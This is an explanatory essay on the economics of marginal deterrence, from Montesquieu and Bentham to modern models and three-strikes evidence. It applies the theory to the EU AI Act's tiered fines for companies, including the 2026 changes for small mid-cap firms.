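# Marginal deterrence and graduated penalties for AI violations

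## What marginal deterrence is and where the idea came from

Marginal deterrence is the effect of penalties on which offence a person or company commits, rather than on whether they commit one at all. The idea belongs to the economics of law enforcement. The usual example is a kidnapper who faces the same sentence whether or not the victim survives, and so has no legal reason to let the victim live. Companies face similar choices. A factory owner may weigh a small discharge of pollutant against a large one, and an AI developer may weigh filing paperwork late against using AI in a way the law bans outright. Lawmakers can try to influence such choices by making penalties rise with harm. The European Union's AI Act, which sorts breaches into tiers with different maximum fines, has at least the outward form of such a system.

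An *expected penalty* is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the authorities impose it. A fine of $1,000 with a 10% chance of conviction has an expected penalty of $100. *Absolute deterrence* discourages people from offending at all. For someone who considers only gains and penalties, it works when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from the offence. *Marginal deterrence* discourages people from choosing a more harmful offence over a less harmful one, through the difference between the two expected penalties. (Economists use "marginal" for the next unit of anything, which here means the extra penalty for the extra harm.) It matters for people whom absolute deterrence has failed to stop. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (2005), notes that such people have a reason to commit the less harmful act if expected penalties rise with harm.

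A penalty schedule lists the penalties for offences of different seriousness. It is steep if penalties rise fast with harm and flat if they do not. A flat schedule can be very harsh. If every offence carries the death penalty, absolute deterrence may be strong, but the penalties themselves provide no marginal deterrence.

### The case for the maximum fine

Anyone who wants low penalties for lesser offences has to answer an argument that the economist Gary Becker made in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated offenders as people who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives, and asked which mix of detection and punishment would minimise the total loss to society. Catching and convicting offenders takes the time of police, judges and juries, while a fine uses almost no resources because it transfers money from the offender to the public.

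Suppose a regulator catches half of all offenders and fines each of them 20, so the expected penalty is 10. A second regulator catches one offender in twenty and fines each of them 200, so the expected penalty is again 10. Risk-neutral offenders, who care only about the average outcome, will offend equally often under either regulator. The harm is the same, but the second regulator spends far less on detection. It could save still more by catching one offender in two hundred and raising the fine to 2,000. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for risk-neutral offenders is to bring the chance of conviction as close to zero as one likes and raise the punishment to compensate.

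Becker did not formally consider an upper limit on the fine, but in practice there is one, if only because nobody can pay more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell credit later writers, themselves included, with seeing that the best fine is then the maximum. If the fine for an offence were below the limit, the state could raise it, cut detection in proportion, and save money with no loss of deterrence. Applied to each offence separately, this argument leads to the same fine for late paperwork as for a catastrophe, though the authorities might still pursue the two with different levels of effort.

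Becker was more cautious than this. Estimates from US state data for seven felonies suggested that the chance of conviction usually deterred offenders more than the size of the punishment did. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk, and the cheapest policy for deterring risk-lovers combines a moderate chance of conviction with a moderate punishment. He also allowed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are extreme. In his model, the optimal punishment and the optimal chance of conviction both rise with the damage an offence does. Without these qualifications, his argument leads to the maximum fine for every offence, which is still the natural starting point because it does save on enforcement costs.

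### The older case for steps

Eighteenth-century writers knew the flat schedule from penal codes that punished both robbery and murder with death. In 1748 the French political philosopher Montesquieu objected that France gave highway robbers the same punishment whether or not they also murdered. He wrote that robbers in China never killed, because only those who murdered were cut to pieces. Robbers in Russia always killed, he said, because robbery and murder carried the same punishment there. He added that English highwaymen did not murder either, because a robber could hope to be transported to the colonies instead of executed and a murderer could not.

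This is thin evidence. Montesquieu gave no counts, and "always" and "never" are hardly credible descriptions of any country's robbers. His reasoning is stronger. In the English case, robbery and murder differed in the prospect of a pardon, so the gap was in the expected penalty and hardly at all in the penalty on the books. In the Russian case, Montesquieu added the robbers' own explanation, that the dead tell no tales. A murdered victim cannot testify, so when the punishments were equal, robbery with murder carried a lower expected penalty than robbery alone, and the robber had a positive reason to kill.

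The Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria took up the subject from Montesquieu in his 1764 treatise, *Of Crimes and Punishments*. He argued that if two crimes harm society unequally but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the greater crime whenever it brings the greater advantage. He imagined a scale of crimes, from those that would dissolve society down to the smallest injustice against one of its members, and a matching scale of punishments. A wise lawmaker, he thought, need only mark the main divisions and keep them in order.

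In a later chapter, on mild punishments, Beccaria wrote that very severe penalties lead people to commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first. Severity also has a limit, because the human body can suffer only so much, however enormous the crime. A lawmaker who already uses the worst punishment for a moderate offence therefore has no harsher one for a terrible crime. A legal cap on fines creates the same problem.

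The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned these remarks into rules. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had printed in 1780 and published in 1789, gave the lawmaker four aims. The first is to prevent every offence worth preventing, which is absolute deterrence. The second is to get someone who is bound to offend to choose the less harmful of two offences that would serve the purpose. The third is to get someone who has settled on an offence to do no more harm than that purpose requires. The fourth is to achieve all this with as little punishment as possible. For the second aim, Bentham cited Montesquieu and set the rule that when two offences compete, the punishment for the greater must be enough to make a man prefer the lesser.

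Bentham divided a single offence into parts and argued that each part should add to the punishment. If a man who gives ten blows is punished no more than a man who gives five, the last five blows go unpunished, and anyone who enjoys giving blows will give them. The same is true of a thief who steals ten shillings when the punishment for stealing five would have been no lighter. Bentham complained that almost every page of every body of laws he had seen broke this rule. In a footnote, Becker describes a cartoon in which the law follows it. A sign on a police car sets the fine at $5 for every mile per hour over the limit and invites drivers to pick the speed they can afford.

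Bentham thought penalties could be graded too finely. The more detailed the provisions, the less likely people are to remember any one of them, and he considered distinctions too complex for the people they address worse than useless. To the objection that people driven by passion don't calculate, he replied that everybody calculates, some less exactly than others. He thought people who want money calculate most of all, and if he was right, his rules should suit companies better than highwaymen.

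### Stigler's thief

Economists wrote little about law enforcement between Bentham and Becker. The phrase "marginal deterrence" seems to have come from *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1970), a response to Becker by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler accepted that enforcement is costly and that heavier punishment appears to add deterrence at no extra cost, which raises the question of why society should not punish every offense as heavily as it can. Becker's framework limits punishment partly by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that society values what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime, and he looked for the limit in the choices that offenders make.

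Stigler argued that offenders, like everyone else, decide at the margin. If the state will execute a man for a minor assault and also for murder, the penalty gives him no additional reason to avoid murder. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Stigler found the same problem in Becker's formula, in which an offence is worth its gain less the fine if the offender is convicted, and the whole gain if not. With the fine and the chance of conviction fixed, that value rises with the gain, so a uniform fine at any level leaves the more profitable of two offences more attractive.

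Stigler's formal condition for marginal deterrence is that, for crimes of every size, the expected gain must not grow faster than the expected punishment as the crime gets larger. He counted the gain only from crimes that succeed, and he let the chance of success depend on how hard the state and the victim try to prevent the crime. He noted that the state pursues large offences more tenaciously than small ones, so part of the increase in expected punishment can come from a higher chance of detection. He also remarked, without developing the point, that doubling or halving an otherwise appropriate schedule of penalties distorts the marginal deterrence of small crimes.

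Stigler, like Bentham before him, found real penalty schedules disappointing. He listed the maximum penalties in US economic statutes and found no consistent scale of seriousness. An illegal freight rebate, for example, could cost a barge operator ten times as much as a trucker. The penalties actually imposed may have followed harm more closely, but Stigler saw little reason to hope so.

### The step rule, worked through

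An offender choosing between two acts prefers the lesser one when the greater would add more to the expected penalty than to the gain. Only the difference between the expected penalties affects this choice, though their sizes matter for absolute deterrence.

A hypothetical firm gains €5 million from a minor breach of a rule and €12 million from a major one. It can commit at most one of them, is risk-neutral, and keeps its gain even if it pays a fine. The regulator detects half of all breaches of either kind, and no fine can exceed €18 million.

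Suppose the lawmakers follow the maximum-fine argument and set both fines at 18. The expected penalty is then 9 for either breach. The firm would lose 4 from the minor breach but make 3 from the major one, so it commits the major breach. Now suppose the lawmakers cut the fine for the minor breach to 3 and keep the fine for the major breach at 18. Choosing the major breach over the minor one now adds 7.5 to the expected penalty but only 7 to the gain. The firm would make 3.5 from the minor breach (5 minus 1.5) and 3 from the major one, so it commits the minor breach.

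| Fine for minor breach | Fine for major breach | Net gain, minor | Net gain, major | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | -4 | 3 | Major breach |
| 3 | 18 | 3.5 | 3 | Minor breach |
| 6 (doubled) | 18 (36, but for the cap) | 2 | 3 | Major breach |
| 1.5 (halved) | 9 | 4.25 | 7.5 | Major breach |
| 8 | 24 (no cap) | 1 | 0 | Minor breach |

The doubled and halved rows support Stigler's remark. Halving both fines also halves the step between them. Doubling the schedule raises the lower fine, but the cap keeps the upper one from rising, so the step shrinks again. In both cases the firm goes back to committing the major breach.

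With a top fine of 18, this firm will choose the minor breach if the fine for it is below 4 and the major breach if it is above 4. A lawmaker who responds to frequent minor breaches by raising the fine from 3 to 10 would therefore push the firm into the major breach. The cap on fines causes this problem. Without it, fines of 8 and 24 would also lead the firm to choose the minor breach, and fines of 12 and 26 would deter both breaches, since the firm would lose by committing either.

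The lower fine that moves the first firm from the major breach to the minor one can also lead a compliant firm to commit the minor breach. A second firm, for example, might gain the same 5 from the minor breach but only 8 from the major one. With both fines at 18, it would lose 4 from the minor breach and 1 from the major one, so it obeys the law. If the fine for the minor breach is cut to 3, the firm gains 3.5 by committing it. Polinsky and Shavell describe this as a conflict between marginal deterrence and deterrence generally: to make the schedule steep enough, the state may have to set penalties for lesser acts so low that they no longer deter those acts adequately.

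Which effect is larger depends on how many firms of each kind there are and how much the harms differ. Suppose a minor breach does harm of 10 and a major one harm of 50. Each firm of the first kind that switches from the major breach to the minor one reduces harm by 40, and each firm of the second kind that commits the minor breach instead of complying adds 10. Counting harm alone, the lenient fine is better as long as there are fewer than four of the second kind for every one of the first. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, and later Mookherjee and Png worked out more general conditions.

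### Desert, repeat offenders and warnings

Many people believe worse acts should bring heavier penalties because the people who commit them deserve it. That belief often leads to the same ranking of penalties as marginal deterrence, but for a different reason. A judge concerned with what offenders deserve will ask what they intended. Beccaria thought this was a mistake and measured crimes only by the harm they do to society.

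The two views also differ on how large fines should be. In the example, the fine of 3 for the minor breach depends on the cap, the detection rate and the firm's gains, none of which relates to blame. If the regulator learned to detect three breaches in four, the top fine would deter the major breach by itself. Lawmakers could then raise the fine for the minor breach from 3 to 7, enough to deter it as well, even though it would be no more blameworthy than before.

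Higher penalties for repeat offenders also differ from marginal deterrence, since they vary with the offender's record and need not vary with the act. A 1938 American food law in Stigler's list allowed up to $1,000 and a year in prison for a first offence of misbranding, and up to $10,000 and three years for a later one. Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons for such rules where deterrence is otherwise too weak. A first conviction is a stronger deterrent if it also raises the penalty for the next offence, and a record helps identify who needs more deterrence. Bentham gave a third reason, that a habitual offender has probably escaped punishment for earlier offences of the same sort. None of these reasons concerns the choice between a lesser and a greater offence, and a higher penalty for repetition can even weaken the incentive to choose the lesser one. If a second minor breach brings the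 maximum fine of 18, a firm with a record is back in the first row of the table and has an incentive to make its next breach a major one.

Some regulators begin with a warning or an order to stop, and fine the firm only if it carries on. The penalty then rises as the firm continues to defy the regulator, regardless of how much harm the original breach did. If a regulator answers every first breach with a warning, the initial penalty is zero for both minor and major breaches, and at that stage the firm in the example compares 5 with 12. A regulator who warns only for minor breaches and fines major ones at once still penalizes major breaches more.

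## When penalties should rise with harm, and what the evidence shows

Lower penalties for lesser offences help only under four conditions. Some people must be willing to offend whatever the penalty, and they must be able to switch between a lesser offence and a greater one. There must be a limit on the top penalty. The authorities must be unable to get the same result more cheaply by catching the greater offence more often.

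Once higher fines or better detection deter both the lesser and the greater offence, as in the earlier example, there is nobody left to steer towards the lesser one. Penalties that rise steeply with harm therefore matter most where an offence is very profitable compared with what the offender can expect to lose.

Whether offenders can switch depends on the offences. A burglar who uses force becomes a robber and still gets the money. A firm that files a form late to save clerical work gains nothing by polluting a river instead, so the fine for one has little bearing on what the fine for the other should be. *Hanged for a Sheep* (Friedman and Sjostrom, 1993) found no necessary relation between the best punishments for crimes between these extremes, which compete with each other although a person might commit both. It also found that the existence of a worse crime tends to lower the best penalty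 for the lesser one, as Bentham and Stigler supposed, but can also raise it.

### Steeper fines or better-aimed detection

The condition about detection has caused the most trouble for the theory. Shavell first assumed that a general level of enforcement effort gives every act the same chance of detection. This is roughly true of police on patrol, who may come across a pickpocket or a murderer. Only the penalty can then differ between acts, and Shavell showed that the best penalties may rise more steeply with harm than they would if each person had only one possible offence in mind. When he instead let the authorities choose a separate level of effort for each act, the best penalties for different acts were equal.

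The earlier example shows why. A fine of 3 for the minor breach, with half of all breaches detected, gives an expected penalty of 1.5. A regulator that can target each type of breach separately gets the same 1.5 by leaving the fine at 18 and detecting one minor breach in twelve. The expected penalty for the major breach is still 9, so the firm still chooses the minor one, and the regulator saves most of the cost of looking for minor breaches. If it spends the savings on looking for major ones, the gap between the two expected penalties widens. As in Becker's argument, the fine stays at its maximum, and the expected penalty rises with harm only because the regulator detects a larger share of major breaches.

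Wilde (1992) came to a similar view in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*. In its most general form, his model does not imply that more harmful acts should carry heavier penalties. Comparisons between different crimes require what he called jointness in the cost of enforcement, roughly that the same spending helps to catch several kinds of offenders. Friedman and Sjostrom made the related point that even if the expected penalty should rise with harm, the penalty set by law needs to do so only if all offences are equally hard to detect. An explosion at a factory is easier to notice than a slow leak, so it can have the higher expected penalty even if the fine is the same.

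Real authorities fall somewhere between Shavell's two cases. An authority can target its effort only if it has some sign of what a person has done before it investigates. A tax office can see the deductions people claim, so it can audit every return that claims more than a set amount. An inspector who has to open a company's books before learning anything is closer to the patrolling police officer, and for that inspector a steeper schedule of fines is more useful than targeting.

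### How low the lower penalties should go

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, model a regulator that monitors all acts at one rate but can prosecute and punish some acts more than others. People in the model choose how harmful an act to commit. Those who gain more from their acts also gain more from each additional bit of harm, so they choose worse acts. The regulator cannot tell how much each person gains. It sets the monitoring rate and the penalties, up to some maximum, to do the best for society as a whole, counting offenders' gains as well as the harm and the cost of enforcement.

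A natural benchmark is for the expected penalty to rise by exactly as much as the harm. If one more tonne of pollutant does €100 of harm and adds €100 to the expected fine, a firm will discharge it only if doing so is worth more than €100. Mookherjee and Png found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

The cap on penalties helps to explain this, as it did in the earlier example. Setting low penalties for the least harmful acts leaves more room to raise penalties for worse ones, but it also allows some minor harmful acts that a slightly higher penalty would have stopped.

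For more harmful acts, the additional expected penalty may be smaller or larger than the additional harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. Penalties can therefore rise with harm without equaling it, and in this model, setting every penalty equal to the harm done would be too harsh for the least harmful acts.

### When investigators are scarce

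Shavell's targeted detection also assumes that an authority can carry out every investigation it planned, however many offences there are. Bond and Hagerty (*Preventing crime waves*, 2009) drop this assumption because tax offices, regulators and police forces cannot hire staff at short notice. An authority that has already paid for its investigators saves no money by leaving minor offences alone, so doing so is no longer a cheaper alternative to graduated penalties.

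When a regulator's staff is fixed, an offender's chance of being investigated also depends on what others do. Suppose a regulator can investigate only one of two firms and picks whichever looks worse from outside. Each firm gains 5 from a minor breach or 12 from a major one, and the fine for either is 18. If both firms commit the major breach, each has a 50% chance of investigation and an expected fine of 9, so both profit. If only one commits it, its chance of investigation might be 70%, and the expected fine of 12.6 would exceed its gain. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which both firms obey because the regulator is free to watch them, and one in which both offend because it is overstretched. Bond and Hagerty call the second outcome a crime wave.

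If the regulator now cuts the fine for the minor breach to 3, both firms end up committing the minor breach, wherever they started. This is an improvement if they started in a crime wave, but it makes things worse if both were obeying the law. Bond and Hagerty prove more generally that during a crime wave there is always some reduction in the lesser penalty that does more good than harm. When crime is low, a reduction often does net harm, especially if the authority has poor information about whom to investigate.

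A modest cut in the penalty for a minor offence can end a wave of major offences without leaving minor ones in its place. While others are committing major offences, a minor offender is less likely to be investigated, which gives offenders a reason to switch to the minor offence. Once everyone has switched, this advantage disappears, and the minor offence may no longer be worth committing either. The model assumes only a few possible acts and an equal taste for crime among offenders, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does suggest that the right penalty for a minor offence depends on how widespread the major one already is.

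### What happened when sentences changed

In 1994 California made its penalty schedule much flatter for people with criminal records. Under its three-strikes law, a conviction for one of a list of "triggering" offences counted as a first strike, and any later felony counted as another. A second strike doubled the sentence for the new felony. A third brought 25 years to life or three times the usual term, whichever was longer, with no additional punishment for violence. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, used the law to test whether a flat schedule leads people to commit worse crimes.

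Her method relied on the order of people's past crimes. Burglary was a triggering offence and theft was not, so someone who had committed a burglary and then a theft already had two strikes, while someone who had committed the theft first had only one. Iyengar measured the difference between people with the same past crimes in different orders, before and after the law, and attributed the change in that difference to the law. The records covered people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999.

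The law reduced reoffending within two years of release by about 9 percentage points (18%) among people facing a second strike and 14 points (28%) among those facing a third. But among people who reoffended while facing a third strike, the probability that the new crime was violent rose by about 9 points. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of their crimes, and burglary and theft a smaller one. Robbery and burglary serve much the same purpose, and the law now punished them similarly.

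Violent crime still fell overall. Iyengar estimated that people giving up crime led to 74,000 fewer violent crimes and 148,000 fewer non-violent ones a year, while the shift to more severe crimes added 21,000 violent ones. So the gain in absolute deterrence was larger than the loss in marginal deterrence, even for violent crime alone. However, Iyengar also estimated that about 50,000 crimes moved to other states because some offenders went there.

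A rising share of violent crime does not prove that offenders switched to it. The share would also rise if the law deterred burglars but not robbers. Iyengar found that about three quarters of the fall in crime came from non-violent offenders, and acknowledged that she had no systematic way to separate the two explanations. She did find signs of switching. For example, a larger share of rapes came with additional charges of burglary or theft, which suggests that offenders had become more willing to use violence during other crimes. The distinction matters for policy because, if robbers were just harder to deter, a lighter sentence for burglary would bring back the burglars without preventing any robberies.

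The results for second strikes fit the simple theory poorly. Doubling every sentence also doubles the gap between the sentences for burglary and robbery, which should push people towards burglary. Instead, the probability that a new crime was violent rose by about 4 percentage points. Iyengar suggests this is because additional years matter less to someone who already faces a long sentence. An equally plausible explanation is that the law deterred mainly non-violent offenders.

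Homicide offers a harsher test, because killing a witness can also reduce the chance of capture. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, studied the 24 states that enacted such laws between 1993 and 1995. They compared homicide rates across all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as age, income and prison population. Homicides were 10–12% higher in the short run and 23–29% higher in the long run than the model predicted without the laws. The long-run rise would mean about 3,300 additional deaths a year. Few offenders would have to change their behaviour to produce such a rise. Marvell and Moody calculate that one additional killing for every thousand violent crimes would raise homicides by about 17%.

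The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with how little most states used their laws. California had sentenced 4,468 people under its law by July 1998, but use was probably negligible in most of the other states. Marvell and Moody reply that offenders may have feared the laws even where prosecutors rarely applied them. The two harshest laws, in California and Georgia, were associated with the smallest increases in homicide, the opposite of what one would first expect. Marvell and Moody suggest that deterrence and longer imprisonment may have offset the additional killings there.

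Homicide was already rising faster in the three-strikes states before the laws took effect, by 3.2% between 1992 and 1993 compared with 0.9% elsewhere. The estimate held after several adjustments for such trends. It fell to 7–8% when Marvell and Moody left out New York, which had no three-strikes law and where homicides dropped by 62% in five years. Detection rates also complicate the explanation, because American police solved about 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of robberies. A robber who killed could therefore face a higher expected penalty even if the sentences were the same. Marvell and Moody accept this point, which they take from Shavell, and argue that killing would benefit a robber only in unusual situations where a surviving witness made capture very likely.

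Other studies of three-strikes laws disagree with Marvell and Moody's. Iyengar found that murder became less common among the crimes of repeat offenders in California, and noted that premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty, so the penalty still rose for murder. Marvell and Moody's estimate for California alone was close to zero, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. The studies disagree more about whether the laws deterred anyone. Marvell and Moody found almost no sign that the laws reduced any type of crime. Iyengar cites a 2001 study by Shepherd that found significant falls in triggering offences, and a 2007 study by Helland and Tabarrok that found the deterrent effect on second-strike offenders was concentrated among the violent ones. The 2007 result is hard to reconcile with a general shift towards violence.

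Italy first narrowed and later widened the gap between its penalties for kidnapping and murder, which allows a more direct test. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, examined kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. After Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, kidnappings became more likely to end in death. After it raised the penalty for murder, the death rate fell again. A general trend towards violence could explain the initial rise but not the later fall. However, national law changed for all kidnappers at once, so other developments in the same years could have contributed. The data may also cover only Sardinia, since an earlier version of the paper, *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (2013), described them as kidnappings there.

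Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, asked whether American sentences resemble the optimal ones in Mookherjee and Png's model. They used a 2004 survey of prison inmates whose crimes went back to 1953. Average sentences for first-degree murder were 30 times as long as those for attempted trespass. The model predicts longer sentences where the maximum punishment is higher, and sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty. It also predicts longer sentences where detection is cheaper, and sentences were also longer where police wages were lower. Both patterns were stronger for severe crimes.

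Crinò and colleagues say that these relations are not causal. They show that lawmakers and judges behave roughly as if they followed the model, but lawmakers and judges may simply believe that worse crimes deserve longer sentences. They also note that states with high crime in the late 1990s later punished severe crimes more heavily and mild ones less, and that crime fell faster there than in other states. But crime would probably have fallen faster in those states anyway, because they were picked out for unusually high crime.

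### From criminals to companies

All of these studies concern individual criminals, and comparable tests on companies or regulatory fines are hard to find. The Italian and homicide results are less relevant to ordinary business decisions, because a kidnapper or robber who kills also removes a witness. A firm that picks the more profitable of two breaches is more like Iyengar's burglar who turns to robbery, but the evidence for that kind of switching is the least certain.

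In some ways companies should respond to a penalty schedule more reliably than criminals do. Marvell and Moody were unsure whether offenders knew about the three-strikes laws, whereas a large company can pay lawyers to read the schedule. Fines also avoid a problem with long prison sentences, which are weaker threats than they appear if the tenth additional year matters less than the first. The tenth million in fines costs a solvent firm as much as the first, at least until the total threatens its survival.

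Other differences make the theory less reliable. The manager who chooses the breach may not bear the fine, and may have left by the time the firm pays it. A firm may also be able to commit both the lesser and the more serious breach, and a lower fine for the lesser one then adds an offence without preventing any. Large fines give firms a reason to spend more on their defence. Marvell and Moody make this point about offenders generally and cite research on antitrust enforcement. If the extra spending lowers the chance that the authorities impose the fine, doubling the top fine less than doubles the expected penalty, so expected penalties rise less steeply with harm than the fines do.

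Iyengar's finding on migration may also apply to companies. Among people who reoffended, the share committing crimes outside California rose by 6 percentage points for those facing a second strike and 8.5 points for those facing a third. If a company moved an activity to another country to avoid a penalty, its departure would look like successful deterrence to the first country's regulator.

The equal-detection models probably understate how much detection varies between corporate breaches. A regulator can notice a missing form on the day it is due, but a harmful practice inside a company may take years to discover. If the regulator detects 90% of missing forms and 10% of harmful practices, the fine for the practice has to be nine times as large just to make the two expected penalties equal, and larger still to give the firm a reason to prefer the missing form.

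## The EU AI Act's three tiers of fines

The AI Act sorts breaches into three tiers of fines by the kind of duty a company has broken. The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. The middle tier covers most other duties, including the duty to mark AI-generated content and the rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and the safety of regulated products. The bottom tier covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request for information.

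Each tier has two ceilings, a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99*, they are €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. For large companies, the higher ceiling applies. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €500 million in the upper two tiers and €750 million in the bottom one.

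For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, the lower figure applies in every tier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this relief in July 2026 to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), but only in the two lower tiers. The law firm Steptoe describes SMCs as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

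### How lawmakers changed the steps

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had a flatter schedule, with ceilings of €30 million or 6% of turnover in the top tier, €20 million or 4% in the middle and €10 million or 2% at the bottom. The final Act of 2024 raised the top ceiling and lowered the other two. This doubled the gap between the top and middle tiers from 2% of turnover to 4%, while the gap between the middle and bottom tiers stayed at 2%. Lawmakers also moved poor training data for high-risk systems from the top tier, where the Commission had put it alongside prohibited practices, to the middle tier, which lowered its ceiling from 6% to 3%.

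The final Act's steeper schedule can offset larger differences in detection. Suppose authorities always fined large companies the maximum. Under the 2021 proposal, a prohibited practice would have had a higher expected penalty than an ordinary breach only if authorities punished it more than two-thirds as often. Under the final Act, the threshold is about 43%. Even that would not be enough in the earlier example, where missing forms were nine times as likely to come to light as hidden practices.

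Lawmakers gave little explanation for the change. The Act's recital on penalties says the common ceilings are meant to strengthen and harmonise fines across the EU, and Article 99 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Neither mentions the choice between a lesser breach and a greater one. The European Parliament proposed four tiers in 2023, at 7%, 4%, 2% and 1%, so bargaining probably had a large influence on the final numbers.

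### The ceilings for three firms

The table shows the maximum fines, in millions of euros, for a large company with a turnover of €10 billion, an SMC with €100 million and an SME with €10 million.

| Firm | Prohibited practice | Most other duties | Misleading information | Step from middle to top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 700 | 300 | 100 | 400 (4% of turnover) |
| SMC, before July 2026 | 35 | 15 | 7.5 | 20 (20% of turnover) |
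| SMC, now | 35 | 3 | 1 | 32 (32% of turnover) |
| SME | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 (4% of turnover) |

For the large company, the step from the fine for an ordinary breach to the fine for a prohibited practice is €400 million. If authorities catch and fine one breach in ten, that step adds only €40 million to the expected penalty, even with every fine at its ceiling. By the step rule, a company that would gain more than €40 million by switching to the prohibited practice will still switch.

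The SMC faces a much steeper schedule. The Digital Omnibus lowered its maximum fine for ordinary breaches but not for prohibited practices, widening the gap between the two from €20 million to €32 million. Authorities could now punish the SMC's prohibited practices about a twelfth as often as its ordinary breaches, and the prohibited practices would still carry the higher expected penalty.

The drawback is weaker absolute deterrence of ordinary breaches. With one breach in ten punished, the SMC's maximum expected fine for an ordinary breach fell from €1.5 million to €300,000. The old ceiling was high enough to deter it from ignoring a duty to save €1 million, but the new one is not. Polinsky and Shavell described this trade-off, but the European Parliament and Council had a different purpose. They wanted to ease the move from SME to SMC, because growing companies suddenly face the rules for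 large ones.

That sudden change remains in the top tier. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, which rises to €35 million once the company outgrows the SME category. Its maximum fine for breaching most other duties stays at €1.5 million. The law therefore deters prohibited practices most strongly among companies that have just outgrown the SME category, though nothing suggests that these companies are the most tempted to engage in them.

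### Where the ceilings and the harm diverge

The tiers depend on the type of duty breached, so a less harmful breach can carry a higher maximum fine. An employer that uses AI to infer the emotions of ten office workers commits a prohibited practice. A provider whose faulty system misjudges thousands of emergency calls breaches a duty for high-risk systems, where the percentage ceiling is less than half as high. This may be unfair, but it barely weakens marginal deterrence, since hardly any company chooses between those two breaches.

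The mismatch matters more when both breaches serve the same purpose. A lender that wants to predict who will repay could break a high-risk duty by using a badly tested credit model, or it could judge applicants on unrelated social behaviour in a way that amounts to banned social scoring. The higher maximum fine for social scoring gives the lender a reason to prefer the badly tested model. That reduces harm if social scoring is the more harmful of the two, but it encourages the worse breach if the model wrongly turns away many more people.

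All prohibited practices also share the same maximum fine. The newest ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, including apps made for that purpose and general image generators that lack adequate safeguards against it. A company with weak safeguards faces the same maximum as a company with none, so the maximum gives it no reason to prefer weak safeguards to none. Any difference in punishment has to come from the fine the authority actually imposes.

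The percentages apply to a company's turnover, regardless of the harm it causes. For a prohibited practice that does €20 million of damage, the maximum fine is €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €35 million for one with a turnover of €400 million. Linking the maximum to size makes sense because a fine that would ruin a small company may be trivial for a very large one. But turnover is a poor guide to what a company gains from a breach, or even to what it can pay. A 7% fine would take three and a half years of profits from a retailer with a turnover of €1 billion and a 2% profit margin, but less than three months of profits from a software company with the same turnover and a 30% margin.

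Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, showed that revenue-based fines weigh more heavily on low-margin firms relative to their illegal profits. These fines can also lead a cartel to raise its prices further, because lower sales mean a lower fine. The Commission's antitrust fines start from sales in the affected market and use total turnover only for the cap, which ties them somewhat more closely to the gain. Article 99 has no such starting point. A conglomerate with a small AI product and a specialist that sells nothing else have the same ceiling if their total turnover is the same, although the specialist may have far more to gain from the breach.

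Read literally, the SME rule sets a maximum fine of zero in every tier for a start-up that had no turnover in the previous year. Authorities could still order the start-up to withdraw its product, but the fines would provide neither absolute nor marginal deterrence.

### From the ceiling to the fine

Article 99 lists ten factors for authorities to consider in each case. The one most closely tied to harm covers the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. Another covers the profits the company made or the losses it avoided. Others concern the company's size, its intent, the precautions it took, whether it reported the breach, how well it cooperated and what it did to limit the harm. The remaining two are fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same breach or the same conduct.

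Several of these factors serve Bentham's third aim, to limit the harm that a determined offender does. A company that has already broken the law can still expect a lower fine if it stops early or helps the people affected. But Article 99 does not assign weights to the factors, so a company cannot work out in advance how much a worse breach would add to its fine.

Privacy regulators have a more definite method for setting fines. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, issued guidelines in 2023 on fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An authority starts with up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10–20% for medium and 20–100% for high. It can reduce that amount for smaller companies, and then adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

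The guidelines do not cover the AI Act, but applying their method to it would change its fines a great deal. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the fine for a prohibited practice of low seriousness would start at no more than €70 million, while the fine for a highly serious breach of an ordinary duty would start between €60 million and €300 million. Fines could then reflect harm even where the tiers do not, but they would also be much smaller than the ceilings suggest. If both breaches were minor and their fines started at 10% of the ceilings, the difference between the fines would be €40 million instead of €400 million. If only one breach in ten were punished, the expected difference would be €4 million.

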